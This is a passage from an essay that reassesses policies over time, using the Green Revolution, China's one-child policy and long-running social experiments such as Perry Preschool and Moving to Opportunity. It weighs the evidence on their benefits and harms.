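They then asked whether infants were more likely to survive when the figure for their village was above the national trend. This removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole country at once, such as a vaccination campaign. They concluded that the new varieties had reduced infant mortality by between 2.4 and 5.3 percentage points. Mortality in the sample fell from 18% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1990s, so the new varieties would account for about a quarter to a half of the decline.

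The effect was larger in South Asia and Latin America than in Africa. In sub-Saharan Africa alone it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that wider adoption there could cut infant mortality by 31%. Boys benefited more than girls, and the benefit to girls was clear only in countries where their school attendance was closer to that of boys. Families may have spent more of their gains on sons than on daughters.

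Indian records allow a more direct test because they show how much land each district planted with the new seeds every year. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that infants were more likely to survive when born in years of wider planting. This held when they compared children of the same mother, so the result can't be explained by healthier families living in the successful districts. They estimate that full coverage would reduce infant mortality by about 27%, close to the 22% implied for South Asia by an earlier version of the international study.

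The gains were largest for low-caste children and those whose mothers had little education. This weakens one form of the complaint about inequality, since poor families in the successful districts shared in the benefits. It doesn't address the inequality between those districts and the ones the seeds never reached. Because farmers applied more fertiliser to the new crops, the estimates should already include the harm from polluted water that Brainerd and Menon found. Infant survival improved on balance, although the chemicals killed some children.

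Bharadwaj and colleagues admit that they had no clean natural experiment. A state that promoted the new seeds in a district may have built schools and roads there at the same time, and comparing siblings does not remove the effects of changes that happened between their births. Wang and colleagues studied 65,362 rural births in China between 1954 and 1987 and found a much smaller improvement with better wheat and maize, about 0.14 percentage points more in areas notably better suited to the crops. They describe this as an association.

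### Men born after 1966

Children who survived infancy because food was plentiful also grew up on a different diet. Before the Green Revolution, many Indians ate millet, barley and sorghum. White rice and wheat then became the staples. Between 1971 and 2014, the prevalence of diabetes in India quadrupled. That rise has many possible causes, including longer lives and less physical work.

In *The Curse of Plenty*, Sekhri and Shastry (2024) tried to isolate the Green Revolution's effect on diabetes. The new seeds needed water at the right time, so production rose fastest in districts with plentiful groundwater. As Sekhri explains in an interview, the American Economic Association's *Agricultural productivity and chronic disease* (2024), they compared men born before 1966, when farmers first received the seeds, with men born afterwards. Diabetes differed more between the two generations in the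 water-rich districts than elsewhere. The result came mainly from areas where rice had become much more common, which suggests that diet was responsible.

They found no such effect in women. Sekhri suggests that diet may affect the sexes differently, or that the women in the data were too young, since women tend to develop diabetes after menopause. Wellesley College's *Nutrition Shock*, an account of an early draft, mentions heart disease as well as diabetes, but according to GGR Newsletter the published paper reports no significant increase in heart disease or high blood pressure, possibly because there were too few data.

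Aditi Singh's *From Blessing to Burden*, a paper written for the academic job market, adds a likely mechanism. She used climate to estimate how much each Indian district could gain by switching to the new wheat and rice. Districts with more to gain adopted more of the new seeds and grew a narrower range of crops, with fewer lentils and less millet. The protein and micronutrients available to people there declined. People exposed to these changes in early childhood grew up shorter on average and were more likely to have metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as high blood sugar and excess weight around the waist that often precedes diabetes.

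These findings are consistent with the evidence on infant deaths. Enough calories can keep a baby alive even if the diet is poor in protein. Some of the shorter adults may also be people who would otherwise have died in infancy, so part of the apparent harm may result from their survival. Singh concludes that worse childhood nutrition can reduce the health benefits of higher income, but does not claim that it cancels them.

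### Prices, wells and weather

All these studies assume that the new seeds caused a large change in farming. Glenn Davis Stone, a professor of environmental science, disputes this for India in *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023). He argues that India was importing wheat in the 1960s because its government had put heavy industry first and accepted cheap American grain to feed the cities. The government also encouraged farmers to grow export crops, and they switched millions of acres from rice to jute. After 1967 the drought was over and the government paid more for wheat, so farmers grew more of it.

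On this account, the wheat boom came at the expense of other crops. A 2019 commentary by Stone, reposted in GMWatch's *Historians rethink the Green Revolution* (2019), reports that growth in rice production slowed from 3.5% a year to 1.9% during the Green Revolution, and growth in all food grains from 2.8% to 1.9%. In his later article, he says that food grain growth resumed at its old rate. The difference presumably depends on which years are counted. The fertiliser used to grow a ton of food rose from 8 kilograms in 1965 to 44 in 1980. India had replaced almost free wheat imports with costlier fertiliser imports.

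The historian Kapil Subramanian makes a related case for irrigation, stressing the spread of wells. The researcher who visited Punjab and Tamil Nadu for the Institute of Development Studies similarly considers groundwater, farm chemicals and government pricing at least as important as the seeds.

The economists' methods exclude some of these explanations more easily than others, and weather is the easiest. Gollin and colleagues compared crops in the same country and year, so a good monsoon affects the comparison only if it favours one crop over another. The end of a drought in 1967 also cannot explain a gap between crops that kept widening for forty years.

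Prices are harder to rule out, because a subsidy for wheat alone would raise wheat yields relative to those of other crops, just as better seed would. This could be a serious flaw if the data covered only India, but to produce the general pattern, many governments would have had to subsidize each crop shortly after its improved varieties were released, from wheat in 1965 to yams in 1990. In Mexico, where farmers had the improved wheat first, yields began to climb in the 1950s. Some evidence also suggests that a crop's price usually fell after the release, as one would expect if better seed were increasing the supply.

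The displacement of crops that Stone describes can also distort the calculation in another way. If farmers give their best land and most of their fertiliser to wheat, wheat yields rise while lentil yields suffer, and the difference between the two exaggerates the gain in food. Gollin and colleagues also checked total yields, which rose more in countries that were better placed to benefit. This is good evidence that the gain was real across developing countries in general, but India may have gained less than the average.

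Wells are the most difficult problem because water and seeds worked together, and a farmer with a pump had more reason to plant the new varieties. Comparing Indian districts therefore can't neatly separate their effects, whether good or bad. Sekhri and Shastry use the presence of groundwater as their measure of the Green Revolution, so anything else that wells brought to those districts, such as richer farmers who did less physical work, could also have contributed to diabetes. Anyone who thinks the seeds hardly mattered should be equally cautious about blaming them for disease.

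### From a billion lives to none

Estimates of the lives saved differ so widely that they can't all measure the same thing. Admirers credit Borlaug with saving a billion people. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*, a press release about the 37-country study, puts the infant deaths prevented at 3 to 6 million a year by 2000. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, introduced Stone's commentary by claiming that the true number was zero.

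| Lives saved | Where the claim appears | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A billion | Popular tributes to Borlaug | Mass starvation of the kind Ehrlich predicted |
| Over 100 million infants | UC San Diego | The same villages with the old varieties |
| None | GMWatch | Indian food production growing as it had before |

The claim that the Green Revolution saved a billion lives is the hardest to defend. It assumes that the famine Ehrlich forecast would otherwise have happened, which nobody can now observe, and it fits badly with the finding that the world would have had more people without the Green Revolution. The estimate of infant deaths prevented is based on measured deaths, but it applies an average from 37 countries to the whole developing world. The estimate that no lives were saved assumes that Indian harvests would have kept growing at their former rate with the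 old seeds. That is questionable because some of the earlier growth came from planting more land, which a country cannot do indefinitely.

The disagreement is partly due to the different periods studied. Stone's evidence concerns India's harvests in the first decade or so, when crops with new varieties were on average only 9% ahead of the others. Droughts and subsidies also affect national totals and could easily hide a difference that small. Economists who follow the same crops for forty years find a much larger difference.

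The rest of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the new seeds. If India could have fed itself by paying farmers more for the wheat they already grew, the seeds deserve little credit for the harvest of 1970 or for the children who survived because of it, however many years one counts. If higher prices would have achieved little because tall wheat topples over, the seeds deserve a good deal of credit from the start. Another fifty years of Indian harvests will not settle this, because they cannot show how much of the old wheat India would have harvested at higher prices.

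The second supposition seems more likely to fit the evidence from other countries, where the same pattern followed the release of one crop after another. Stone is still right that good policy could have prevented much of the hunger that people feared, and that the claim that famine was averted is partly a guess.

### From harvests to diabetes

The effects of the Green Revolution appeared in a fairly clear order. Larger wheat harvests came first, within a few seasons of the 1965 releases, and were easy to see in official statistics. India's dependence on fertiliser grew almost as fast, and by 1980 its fertiliser use per ton of food had risen more than fivefold.

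Income took longer to respond. The countries best placed to benefit started to pull ahead in about 1975, and their populations began to grow more slowly than others' during the 1980s. Infant deaths fell gradually as the seeds spread from district to district, so the benefit began in the 1960s but was still increasing in the 1990s. Economists published the main estimates of all three effects only in 2020 and 2021, because they needed decades of surveys and methods for combining them with crop maps. A well-informed critic in 1980 could therefore have described the pesticides quite accurately but would have had no good estimate of how many children the seeds had saved.

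Groundwater depletion is slower still and harder to date. Each season of pumping lowers the water table slightly unless rain refills it, and a farmer may notice nothing until the well runs dry. In the Tamil Nadu villages, the new rice brought three harvests a year for decades before most farmers had to give them up. Depletion also threatens the earliest benefit, high yields, because they depend on irrigation.

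The effects on chronic disease came last. Men born in 1967 turned 45 in 2012, so no study could have measured diabetes in their generation's middle age much before then. If Sekhri is right that women develop the disease later, researchers may only now be able to find out whether the change of diet also affected women born that year, who turned 50 in 2017.

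## China's one-child policy

Where the Green Revolution raised crop yields, women had fewer children without being ordered to. From 1980, the Chinese government limited most city couples to one child, though it soon let many rural couples have a second if the first was a girl. It now pays parents to have babies. China's population is ageing and shrinking, but much of what people hold against the policy could be seen without hindsight, because it was official practice in the first three years.

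### Two children, then one

China restricted births before it introduced the one-child limit. In 1973 the government announced a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", meaning later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. According to *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019), officials encouraged women in cities to wait until 25 to marry and to have at most two children, and women in the countryside to wait until 23 and have at most three. Demographers disagree about how voluntary this was, but births fell very fast. The total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if a given year's birth rates continued, fell from almost six in 1970 to 2.8 in 1979.

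The leadership still expected to miss its target of 1.2 billion people by 2000. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) describes the projections that politicians used as scientific proof. Song Jian, a missile scientist, calculated that without drastic measures China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080. He assumed that women would keep having three children each for a century, although fertility had halved in the previous ten years and was already below three. The Communist Party announced the one-child limit nationally on 25 September 1980, in an open letter to its members, according to *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*. Its planners intended the limit as an emergency measure lasting about 30 years.

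Until 1983 officials enforced the limit through "shock drives". They fitted women with intrauterine devices after a first birth, sterilised couples after a second, and ran abortion campaigns aimed at third pregnancies. According to Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, nearly a quarter of Chinese women underwent sterilisation in the early 1980s and the abortion rate doubled. Parents who had an unauthorised child could lose 10 to 20% of their wages for 3 to 14 years, and the child could be excluded from public schools.

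Rural families resisted, partly because they wanted sons. In 1984 the government began to let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, initially in six provinces and by the end of 1989 in eighteen. There were also exemptions for ethnic minorities, people in dangerous jobs and parents of a disabled child. With these exemptions, the limit averaged about 1.5 children per couple. Then enforcement tightened again. A 1991 decree made local officials personally responsible for population targets, and they could lose their jobs for missing them. In many provinces fines rose to two or three times the average annual salary, and parents could pay them off over 7 or 14 years.

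In 2013 the government allowed couples to have a second child if either partner was an only child. It replaced the one-child limit with a two-child limit on 1 January 2016. Golley's *Population and the Economy* reports that many commentators called this too little, too late, because the state was still deciding how many children people could have. A three-child limit followed in 2021. Within weeks, the government abolished the penalties for exceeding it, so the limit has little practical effect.

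### A prize for fewer births, a subsidy for more

In 1983, while China's shock drives were still going on, the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, and Qian Xinzhong, the Chinese minister in charge of birth planning.

China's health officials now have to encourage births rather than limit them. Parents receive 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three, and the last year of kindergarten is free. Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) reports that by August the subsidy for 2026 had reached more than 25 million children. China has also taxed condoms and contraceptive drugs at 13% since January 2026. Some local officials track women's menstrual cycles and issue guidelines to reduce medically unnecessary abortions, according to Telegraph India's *China birthrate hits record low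 again despite aggressive push to boost fertility*.

Births have still fallen, from 10.62 million in 2021 to 9.02 million in 2023 and, after a rise to 9.54 million in 2024, to 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). The 2025 birth rate was the lowest since at least 1949. With 11.31 million deaths, the population shrank by 3.39 million to 1.405 billion, a figure repeated in the official yearbook that Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026) summarises. The national subsidy began only in 2025, after most of that year's babies had been conceived, so it is too early to call it a failure. The government aims only to keep the number of births stable, according to Reuters' *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026).

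### Four hundred million births

The best-known defence of China's birth control is the claim, made in 2006 by the minister responsible, Zhang Weiqing, that it had prevented 400 million births since 1970. Wang and colleagues traced this figure to a study sponsored by the predecessor of Zhang's ministry. The study extended the 1950 to 1970 trend in China's birth rate in a straight line to 1998 and counted the shortfall from that line as prevented births, 338 million in total. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a vice-minister repeated the figure of 400 million but counted from 1980, which credited the one-child policy with all the births prevented by the earlier campaign.

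Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong called the claim "entirely bogus" in 2015. They pointed out that about three-quarters of the fall in fertility had happened in the 1970s, before the one-child policy began. Wang and Cai had also found 16 countries whose birth rates in 1970 were similar to China's. The average birth rate in those countries fell to 21 per thousand by 1998, whereas the official study had assumed that China's would have fallen only to 28 without the policy.

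But they did not calculate how many people China would have had if its fertility had followed that average. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China’s Birth Restrictions*, did so and got 1,869 million for 2015. The actual population was 1,349 million by his estimate, a difference of 520 million. To divide this between the two policies, he ran another projection. It started in 1980 with a population that included the children the 1970s campaign had prevented, and then followed China's actual birth rates. It reached 1,471 million by 2015, so the two effects are

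1970s campaign: 1,471 − 1,349 = 122 million

one-child policy: 1,869 − 1,471 = 398 million.

Goodkind therefore attributes about 400 million to the one-child policy alone. Its share is so large because the policy lasted 35 years and because girls who were never born did not become mothers. By 2012, most of the missing births were children these girls would have had.

The weak point in Goodkind's estimate is its assumption about what fertility would have been in 1980 without the policy. Wang and colleagues reproduced the result and found that it requires fertility to jump from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980, the level of the 16 countries at that time. When they assumed a rebound to just over three, which is closer to what Goodkind's text describes, the estimated effect fell to between 130 and 239 million.

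Goodkind has since defended the claim that fertility would have rebounded to four births per woman without the one-child limit. He argues that women who had postponed children in the 1970s would have wanted to catch up, and that the end of collective farming made pregnancies harder to monitor and left parents dependent on their children in old age. These are good reasons to expect some rebound. His remaining reason, that a rush of weddings and first births followed when the government relaxed its rules on late marriage in 1980, is weaker. Officials probably relaxed those rules because they thought the one-child limit had made them unnecessary, so without the limit there might have been no rush.

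This objection applies to the 398 million but not to the 520 million, which doesn't assume a sudden jump in fertility. That estimate is based on 16 countries where fertility declined gradually from about China's level in 1970. Wang and colleagues doubt that those countries are a good comparison, because Chinese women in the 1970s were unusually healthy and well educated for such a poor country and might have had fewer children even without the policy.

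Gietel-Basten and colleagues let a computer choose the comparison. Their method, called synthetic control, gives other countries weights so that their weighted average resembles China before a policy began. The policy's effect in any later year is then

effect = China's fertility − sum over other countries of (weight × fertility).

For the 1973 campaign, India, Jordan and Thailand received the largest weights. The campaign reduced the population by about 85 million by the end of the 1970s. For the one-child policy, South Korea received 75% of the weight and Thailand 16%, and the estimated effect was not statistically significant. Taken literally, the estimate implies that China had 70 million more people in 2015 than it would have had without the policy.

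Goodkind objects that South Korea was then developing perhaps faster than any other country, so its fertility was bound to fall quickly. The data requirements also excluded 123 countries, most of which had higher fertility. He asks how a policy that sterilised so many women could have made no difference. His objections make it hard to accept that the policy had no effect, but they do not show that the figure of 400 million is correct.

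| Policy | Estimated reduction in population | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| All birth control since 1970 | 520 million by 2015 (Goodkind) | The average fertility of 16 countries |
| All birth control since 1970 | 360 million by 2015 (Goodkind) | Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy from the late 1980s |
| One-child policy | 400 million by 2015 (Goodkind) | The 16 countries from 1980, after a sudden jump in fertility |
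| One-child policy | 130 to 239 million by 2015 (Wang and colleagues) | The same method with a smaller rebound |
| One-child policy | No significant effect (Gietel-Basten and colleagues) | The 1970s campaign continuing, with fertility mostly like South Korea's |

The estimates for the one-child policy also differ in what they compare it with. Goodkind's subtraction compares it with having no birth limits after 1980. Wang and colleagues think it should be compared with continuing the 1970s campaign, and for judging the decision they are right, because that option was available. In 1979 a Chinese scholar named Liang had proposed a two-child limit with late marriage and wide spacing between births. The demographers John Bongaarts and Susan Greenhalgh calculated in 1985 that his plan could have kept the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. On Goodkind's figures, the harsher policy missed that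 target by about 50 million. The decision therefore looks poor even by its makers' own aims, and they could have tested the milder plan before they chose.

### What nobody needed hindsight to see

The coercion was publicly known at the time. Sterilisation after a second birth was official policy, and rural opposition was strong enough to win the 1984 exemption. Goodkind cites Mosher's 1983 work on coercion in the earlier campaign and a 1990 book in which John Aird called the whole programme "coercive in central design and intent".

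Some of the long-term damage was foreseeable too. Bongaarts and Greenhalgh wrote in 1985 that critics had already paid much attention to the policy's effects on the age structure, only children and sex inequality. They feared that it would also weaken families' ability to care for the old. A government that cuts births sharply can work out that it will have fewer workers per pensioner decades later.

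The size of these effects became clear later. At the end of 2025, people aged 65 and over made up 15.9% of the population, and those aged 60 and over 23%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. The ratio of boys to girls at birth, normally between 103 and 107 boys per 100 girls, rose from 107 in 1970 to nearly 117 in 2010, according to estimates that Goodkind used. Some of the missing girls were alive but unregistered because their parents hid them from officials, and others were missing because of sex-selective abortion. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经, in *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026), gives the ratio for 2025 as 111.5, so the imbalance has persisted for a decade after the one-child limit ended.

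Officials were surprised that births did not recover after repeal, having warned for years that births would surge without the limit. Basten and Jiang (2015), in *Fertility in China*, correctly doubted that there was much pent-up demand for children. Demographers still disagree about why births stayed low. Goodkind thinks two decades of harsh penalties led parents to want fewer children. Wang and colleagues give more weight to education, city life and rising incomes, and note that fertility is also very low in Taiwan and Singapore, where the Chinese government's limits never applied. The policy also reduced the number of women now old enough to have children, as Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) mentions.

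How much the policy is to blame for China's ageing depends on how many births it prevented, which is disputed. If it prevented few, China would have aged almost as fast without it, and the forced abortions achieved practically nothing. If it prevented hundreds of millions, it achieved much more of what its planners wanted but also contributed much more to today's shortage of young people. The policy harmed individuals however many births it prevented overall. Wang and colleagues give the example of parents who lost their only child and could not have another.

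### From population control to reproductive rights

With the 1983 award, we can separate a change of values from a change of evidence. Suppose a judge in 1983 knows about the shock drives and counts only effects up to that year. If the standard is population control, the judge would credit the policy with holding births down and regard compulsion as regrettable, or perhaps not count it against the policy at all. If the standard is reproductive rights, meaning that people should decide for themselves whether and when to have children, the judge would condemn the policy. The judge could reach either verdict without knowing what happened in 2025. As with the birds on the drained marsh, officials knew about the women's loss of choice and left it out of their assessment.

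In 1994, the United Nations population conference in Cairo endorsed the standard of reproductive rights and rejected birth control programmes driven by government targets. China committed itself to the new approach and from 1995 allowed couples more choice of contraceptives, but it kept the one-child limit for another two decades. Some people had condemned the coercion as a violation of reproductive rights long before Cairo, but now international institutions were increasingly adopting that standard too, which made another award like the one in 1983 much harder to imagine.

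Some later assessments were still favorable. In 2014 The Economist ranked the one-child policy fourth among actions that had slowed global warming, and in 2017 the UN's resident coordinator in Kenya called China "an example to the rest of the developing countries" in family planning. People who care most about emissions or population growth can still approve of the policy for much the same reason as the judges of 1983.

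A change of standard does not explain the Chinese government's own reversal either. In 1980 it wanted fewer births because it thought they would make the country richer and more powerful. It now wants more because it needs workers to support the old. Its circumstances and forecasts have changed, but its standard barely has. Someone who believes in reproductive rights would object both to some urban employers requiring urine tests in the 1990s to catch unauthorised pregnancies and to some local officials now tracking menstrual cycles in the hope of more pregnancies.

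The essential facts about forced abortion and sterilisation were available from the start, so most of the moral condemnation of them comes from a change in the standard used to judge the policy. That change explains much less of the alarm about ageing and low fertility, which grew as people saw the effects accumulate.

By preventing births, the policy also helped determine who is alive to judge it. Many of today's Chinese adults grew up as only children under its rules. In surveys around 2008, most parents in Jiangsu and Shanghai who were allowed two children said they intended to have one, usually because of the cost. Goodkind suggests that they may not have realised how far the policy had shaped their wishes, which makes it harder to say how much their approval of small families should count in the policy's favour.

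## Social experiments followed for decades

Estimates of the one-child policy's effect differ widely because nobody can observe what would have happened in China without it. A randomised trial removes much of that difficulty. Researchers assign places in a programme by lottery, and the outcomes of the people who lose show roughly how the winners would have fared without a place.

Drawing lots matters because families who seek out a programme differ from families who don't. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of Georgia's state preschools that matched children who had attended with similar children who had not. By third grade, at age eight or nine, poor children who had attended scored better than those who had not, while richer children who had attended scored worse. But nobody had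 tested the children before preschool, so differences between the families could explain both results. A lottery spreads such differences evenly across the two groups, apart from chance.

The comparison group also stays the same for as long as the trial lasts, whereas critics of a national policy can always propose another counterfactual. The verdict on a trial can change only because time has passed or because researchers have measured a different outcome or analysed the data in a new way. The main threat is that the people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

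A trial compares a programme only with what people who weren't offered it did instead. When Boston used a lottery to fill places at popular preschool sites, 72% of the children who missed their first choice went to another of the city's preschools, and only about 3% attended no preschool. Third-grade results showed no difference between lottery winners and losers, but this is weak evidence about the effect of preschool itself.

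### Perry Preschool

David Weikart started the Perry Preschool Project in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in the 1960s to test whether preschool could raise the IQ of poor children. All 123 children were black and had low IQ scores. According to the American Academy of Political and Social Science, 58 went to the preschool and 65, the control group, had no preschool. The control group's scores averaged 79. The preschool's teachers also visited each pupil one afternoon a week, often drawing the mother into the lesson, and parents met in groups every month.

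By its own aim, the project failed. The children's scores rose at first, but Education Week (2019) reports that follow-ups found no lasting gain in IQ. Researchers went back to the participants at 19, 27, 40 and 54, and found differences in other parts of their lives. Baulos, García and Heckman (2024), in *Perry Preschool at 50*, give these averages:

| Outcome | Control group | Preschool group | p-value |
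|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 52% | 72% | 0.021 |
| Finished college | 5% | 7% | 0.453 |
| Average earnings, ages 20 to 40 (2021 dollars) | 16,299 | 24,126 | 0.018 |
| Never arrested by 54 | 46% | 64% | 0.039 |
| Days in jail or prison by 54 | 1,327 | 946 | 0.237 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this favourable if the preschool had no effect. The tests were only for benefit. Testing for harm as well would roughly double the p-values, leaving graduation and earnings below the usual threshold of 0.05 but pushing arrests above it. Physical health at 54 was no better in the preschool group. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, reports that the preschool group had fewer convictions for violent crimes but had gone through drug or alcohol rehabilitation about as often since age 40.

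Critics object that the trial is tiny. The gap in high school graduation amounts to about a dozen people. Staff also departed from strict random assignment, and the groups differed at the start, when 91% of mothers in the preschool group had no job, against 69% in the control group. In *The Perry Preschoolers at Late Midlife*, Heckman and Karapakula use tests designed for small samples and make near worst-case assumptions about how staff departed from random assignment. They still find benefits in crime, employment, health and skills, especially for men. Chance and flawed random assignment are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the size of each benefit remains uncertain.

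The trial's age is a harder problem. Children who miss a preschool place today are more likely to have other childcare, and their parents are generally better educated, so a new programme has less to add. Baulos and colleagues reply that they want to learn how Perry worked, not copy it. They found that it improved a measure of the mothers' parenting, and that better parenting was associated with higher skills some fifty years later. These findings are a good reason to try home visits again, but they can't show that a modern preschool would have Perry's effects.

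They also dispute that the gain in ability ever faded. At 54, the preschool group scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the control group on cognitive tests, which put its average member ahead of about 68% of the control group. But these tests, which involve pattern puzzles and naming the colours of printed words, differ from the IQ test the children took. The childhood gain may have faded and an advantage reappeared later, or the newer tests may measure something the IQ test didn't.

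A second study by Weikart's organisation, HighScope, shows how much an early test can miss. It compared Perry's approach with a traditional nursery school and with a scripted method called Direct Instruction. All three raised IQ, but at 15 the Direct Instruction group had committed five times as many acts of property violence, and researchers found similar problems at 23. HighScope was testing its own curriculum against rivals, so the result needs some caution.

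By the latest follow-up, many participants had grown-up children. Among sons aged 23 or over, 67% of those with a parent in the preschool group had jobs, compared with 48% in the control group. Daughters of the preschool group were more likely to finish high school than daughters of the control group, but no more likely to finish college. The preschool had little effect on how many children participants had, or when, which makes the comparison fairer, but it still depends on the same small group of families.

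### Moving to Opportunity

Moving to Opportunity was much larger. Between 1994 and 1998, the US housing department held a lottery among about 4,600 families living in high-poverty public housing in five cities. Some won a voucher they could use only in a low-poverty neighbourhood, others won an ordinary housing voucher, and the rest received no voucher.

The official final evaluation, *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program*, covered housing, health, income, crime and education. Ten to fifteen years after the lottery, adults who had won vouchers were healthier and happier than those who had not, but no better off financially. Their children had done no better at school, and some results were better for girls and worse for boys.

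But the youngest children had not yet started work. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to follow the children into adulthood and grouped them by their age when the family moved. Those who moved before 13 were more likely to attend college and less likely to become single parents. In their mid-twenties they earned about 31% more than similar children in the control group. Those who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than if they had stayed, so an average over all ages mixed gains with losses. J-PAL's *Moving to Opportunity* suggests that moving disrupts children's lives, and that older children have too few years left in the new neighbourhood to make up for it.

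One objection to this division by age is that anyone who splits a disappointing trial into enough subgroups will eventually find one in which the programme seems to have worked. At the usual threshold, about one in twenty independent tests of a useless programme gives a significant result by chance.

Luck is a less likely explanation here for two reasons. First, the gains were smaller the older the children were when they moved, as one would expect if each year in a better neighbourhood helps, and a lucky subgroup would not usually fit that pattern. Second, the finding came late mostly because the children had to grow up. Nobody could have tested the adult earnings of a child who moved at five until about twenty years later. The exact cut-off at 13 deserves less confidence than the general trend.

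A newer study found a similar pattern. Business Report's *Study* (2026) summarises research by Chetty and others on HOPE VI, a federal programme that replaced run-down public housing with mixed-income developments. Adult residents gained little, but children who grew up in the new developments earned about 16% more as adults. HOPE VI did not choose its sites by lottery, and Chetty worked on both studies, so this research supports the trial's findings but is not an independent repeat of it.

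Some benefits have not appeared so far. The children in Moving to Opportunity did not become more likely to vote, and Route Fifty (2019) described a health follow-up that found larger benefits for children than for adults. Its lead researcher, Pollack, said the adults' benefits might "show up after 20 years". That is possible, but a defender of any programme could say the same, so the prediction is useful only if someone specifies in advance what should improve and by when.

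### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Waiting can also reveal harm. Richard Clark Cabot founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to prevent delinquency. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) report in *Cohort Profile* that it enrolled 506 underprivileged boys aged 5 to 13 from two neighbouring cities in Massachusetts. McCord (1990), in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*, notes that it did not rely on volunteers and included well-behaved boys as well as difficult ones. Staff matched the boys in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for the programme, which began in 1939. The chosen boy received counselling and other help for about five years, while the other only provided information about himself.

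Evaluations in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in crime between the groups, according to Northeastern University. The programme, though well meant, appeared to have been a waste of money.

Joan McCord, a criminologist, began tracing the men in 1975, when they were in their forties. She searched court, hospital, alcoholism clinic and death records, and by January 1979 she had located 98% of the men (McCord, 2009). Those who had received help were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to have suffered from alcoholism, mental illness or heart trouble, and to have died before 35. In *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, McCord (1978) also found that these men had lower-status jobs and were less satisfied with their work.

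Many of the men nevertheless remembered the programme as helpful. They may have been right that their counsellors were kind and attentive, but only the control group could show how their lives might have gone without one.

McCord examined many outcomes, so some of the differences she found could have arisen by chance. All the differences she reported were in the direction of harm, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. But drinking can contribute to crime, illness and early death, so these outcomes are not independent evidence. Dropout barely affects the findings from official records, but it matters more for job satisfaction, because only 347 men answered a questionnaire or gave an interview.

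Brandon Welsh later led a fourth follow-up to see whether the difference in mortality had lasted into old age. By then most of the men had died, and he found no significant difference between the groups. This does not refute the earlier finding, because everyone eventually dies, so the number of deaths in each group evens out even if one group dies sooner. To measure the harm, researchers would have to count the years of life lost. The project's website, Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, still lists the effects on the men's children as an open question.

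### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten

Perry's success encouraged American states to fund pre-kindergarten, a year of preschool for four-year-olds, on a far larger scale. Tennessee extended its programme across the state in 2005. Many sites had more applicants than places, so researchers at Vanderbilt University arranged for 79 sites to admit children by lottery. The trial covers 2,990 children from low-income families who applied for 2009–10 or 2010–11. Among control children whose parents gave interviews, 63% stayed in home-based care, and most of the others went to private childcare or Head Start, the federal preschool programme.

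A lottery win did not always mean attendance. Of the 1,852 children with an offer, 87% attended. So did 34% of the 1,138 in the control group, who found places in other ways. Durkin and colleagues therefore compared everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not, whatever they did next. This preserves the benefit of the lottery but dilutes the effect of the programme. To estimate the effect on children who attended because of an offer, one divides by the difference in attendance:

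effect of attending = effect of an offer ÷ (0.87 − 0.34).

In sixth-grade maths, children offered a place scored 6.5 points lower on average. The estimated effect of attending is therefore about −12 points, or a third of a standard deviation.

At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, children who attended were ahead in literacy, language and maths, especially if they had started with low scores or did not speak English at home. Most of this lead had gone a year later, and Vanderbilt University's *Pre-K in TN* (2015) reported that the benefits were significant at first and then faded. But in the third-grade state test results, published in 2018, the children who had attended were behind in maths and science. By sixth grade they were further behind in both subjects and also behind in English.

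The results for behaviour were similar. By the end of sixth grade, schools had recorded an offence for 27.3% of the children offered a pre-kindergarten place and 23.4% of the others. Children offered a place were also more likely to have a special education plan (11.7% against 8.4%). Earlier screening may explain part of this difference, because most pre-kindergarten classes were in elementary schools, which had an extra year to identify children's difficulties.

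The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and about a tenth of the children had no state records by sixth grade. When the researchers filled these gaps with statistical estimates, the test results hardly changed, but the differences in special education and serious misbehaviour shrank and were no longer statistically significant. The early gains came from a smaller sample, because many parents did not reply to a request for consent. A separate team reanalysed the results up to third grade with other methods and reached similar conclusions. The lower test scores are therefore well supported, but the findings on behaviour and special education are less secure.

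Steven Barnett, who directs the National Institute for Early Education Research, suggested that the children's later schooling might be at fault, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. The Vanderbilt researchers reply that both groups went on to schools and teachers of similar quality, so later schooling cannot by itself explain why one group did worse. It may still affect whether gains last. Among the about 12% of children who had both better schools and better teachers, pre-kindergarten had a positive effect on third-grade scores.

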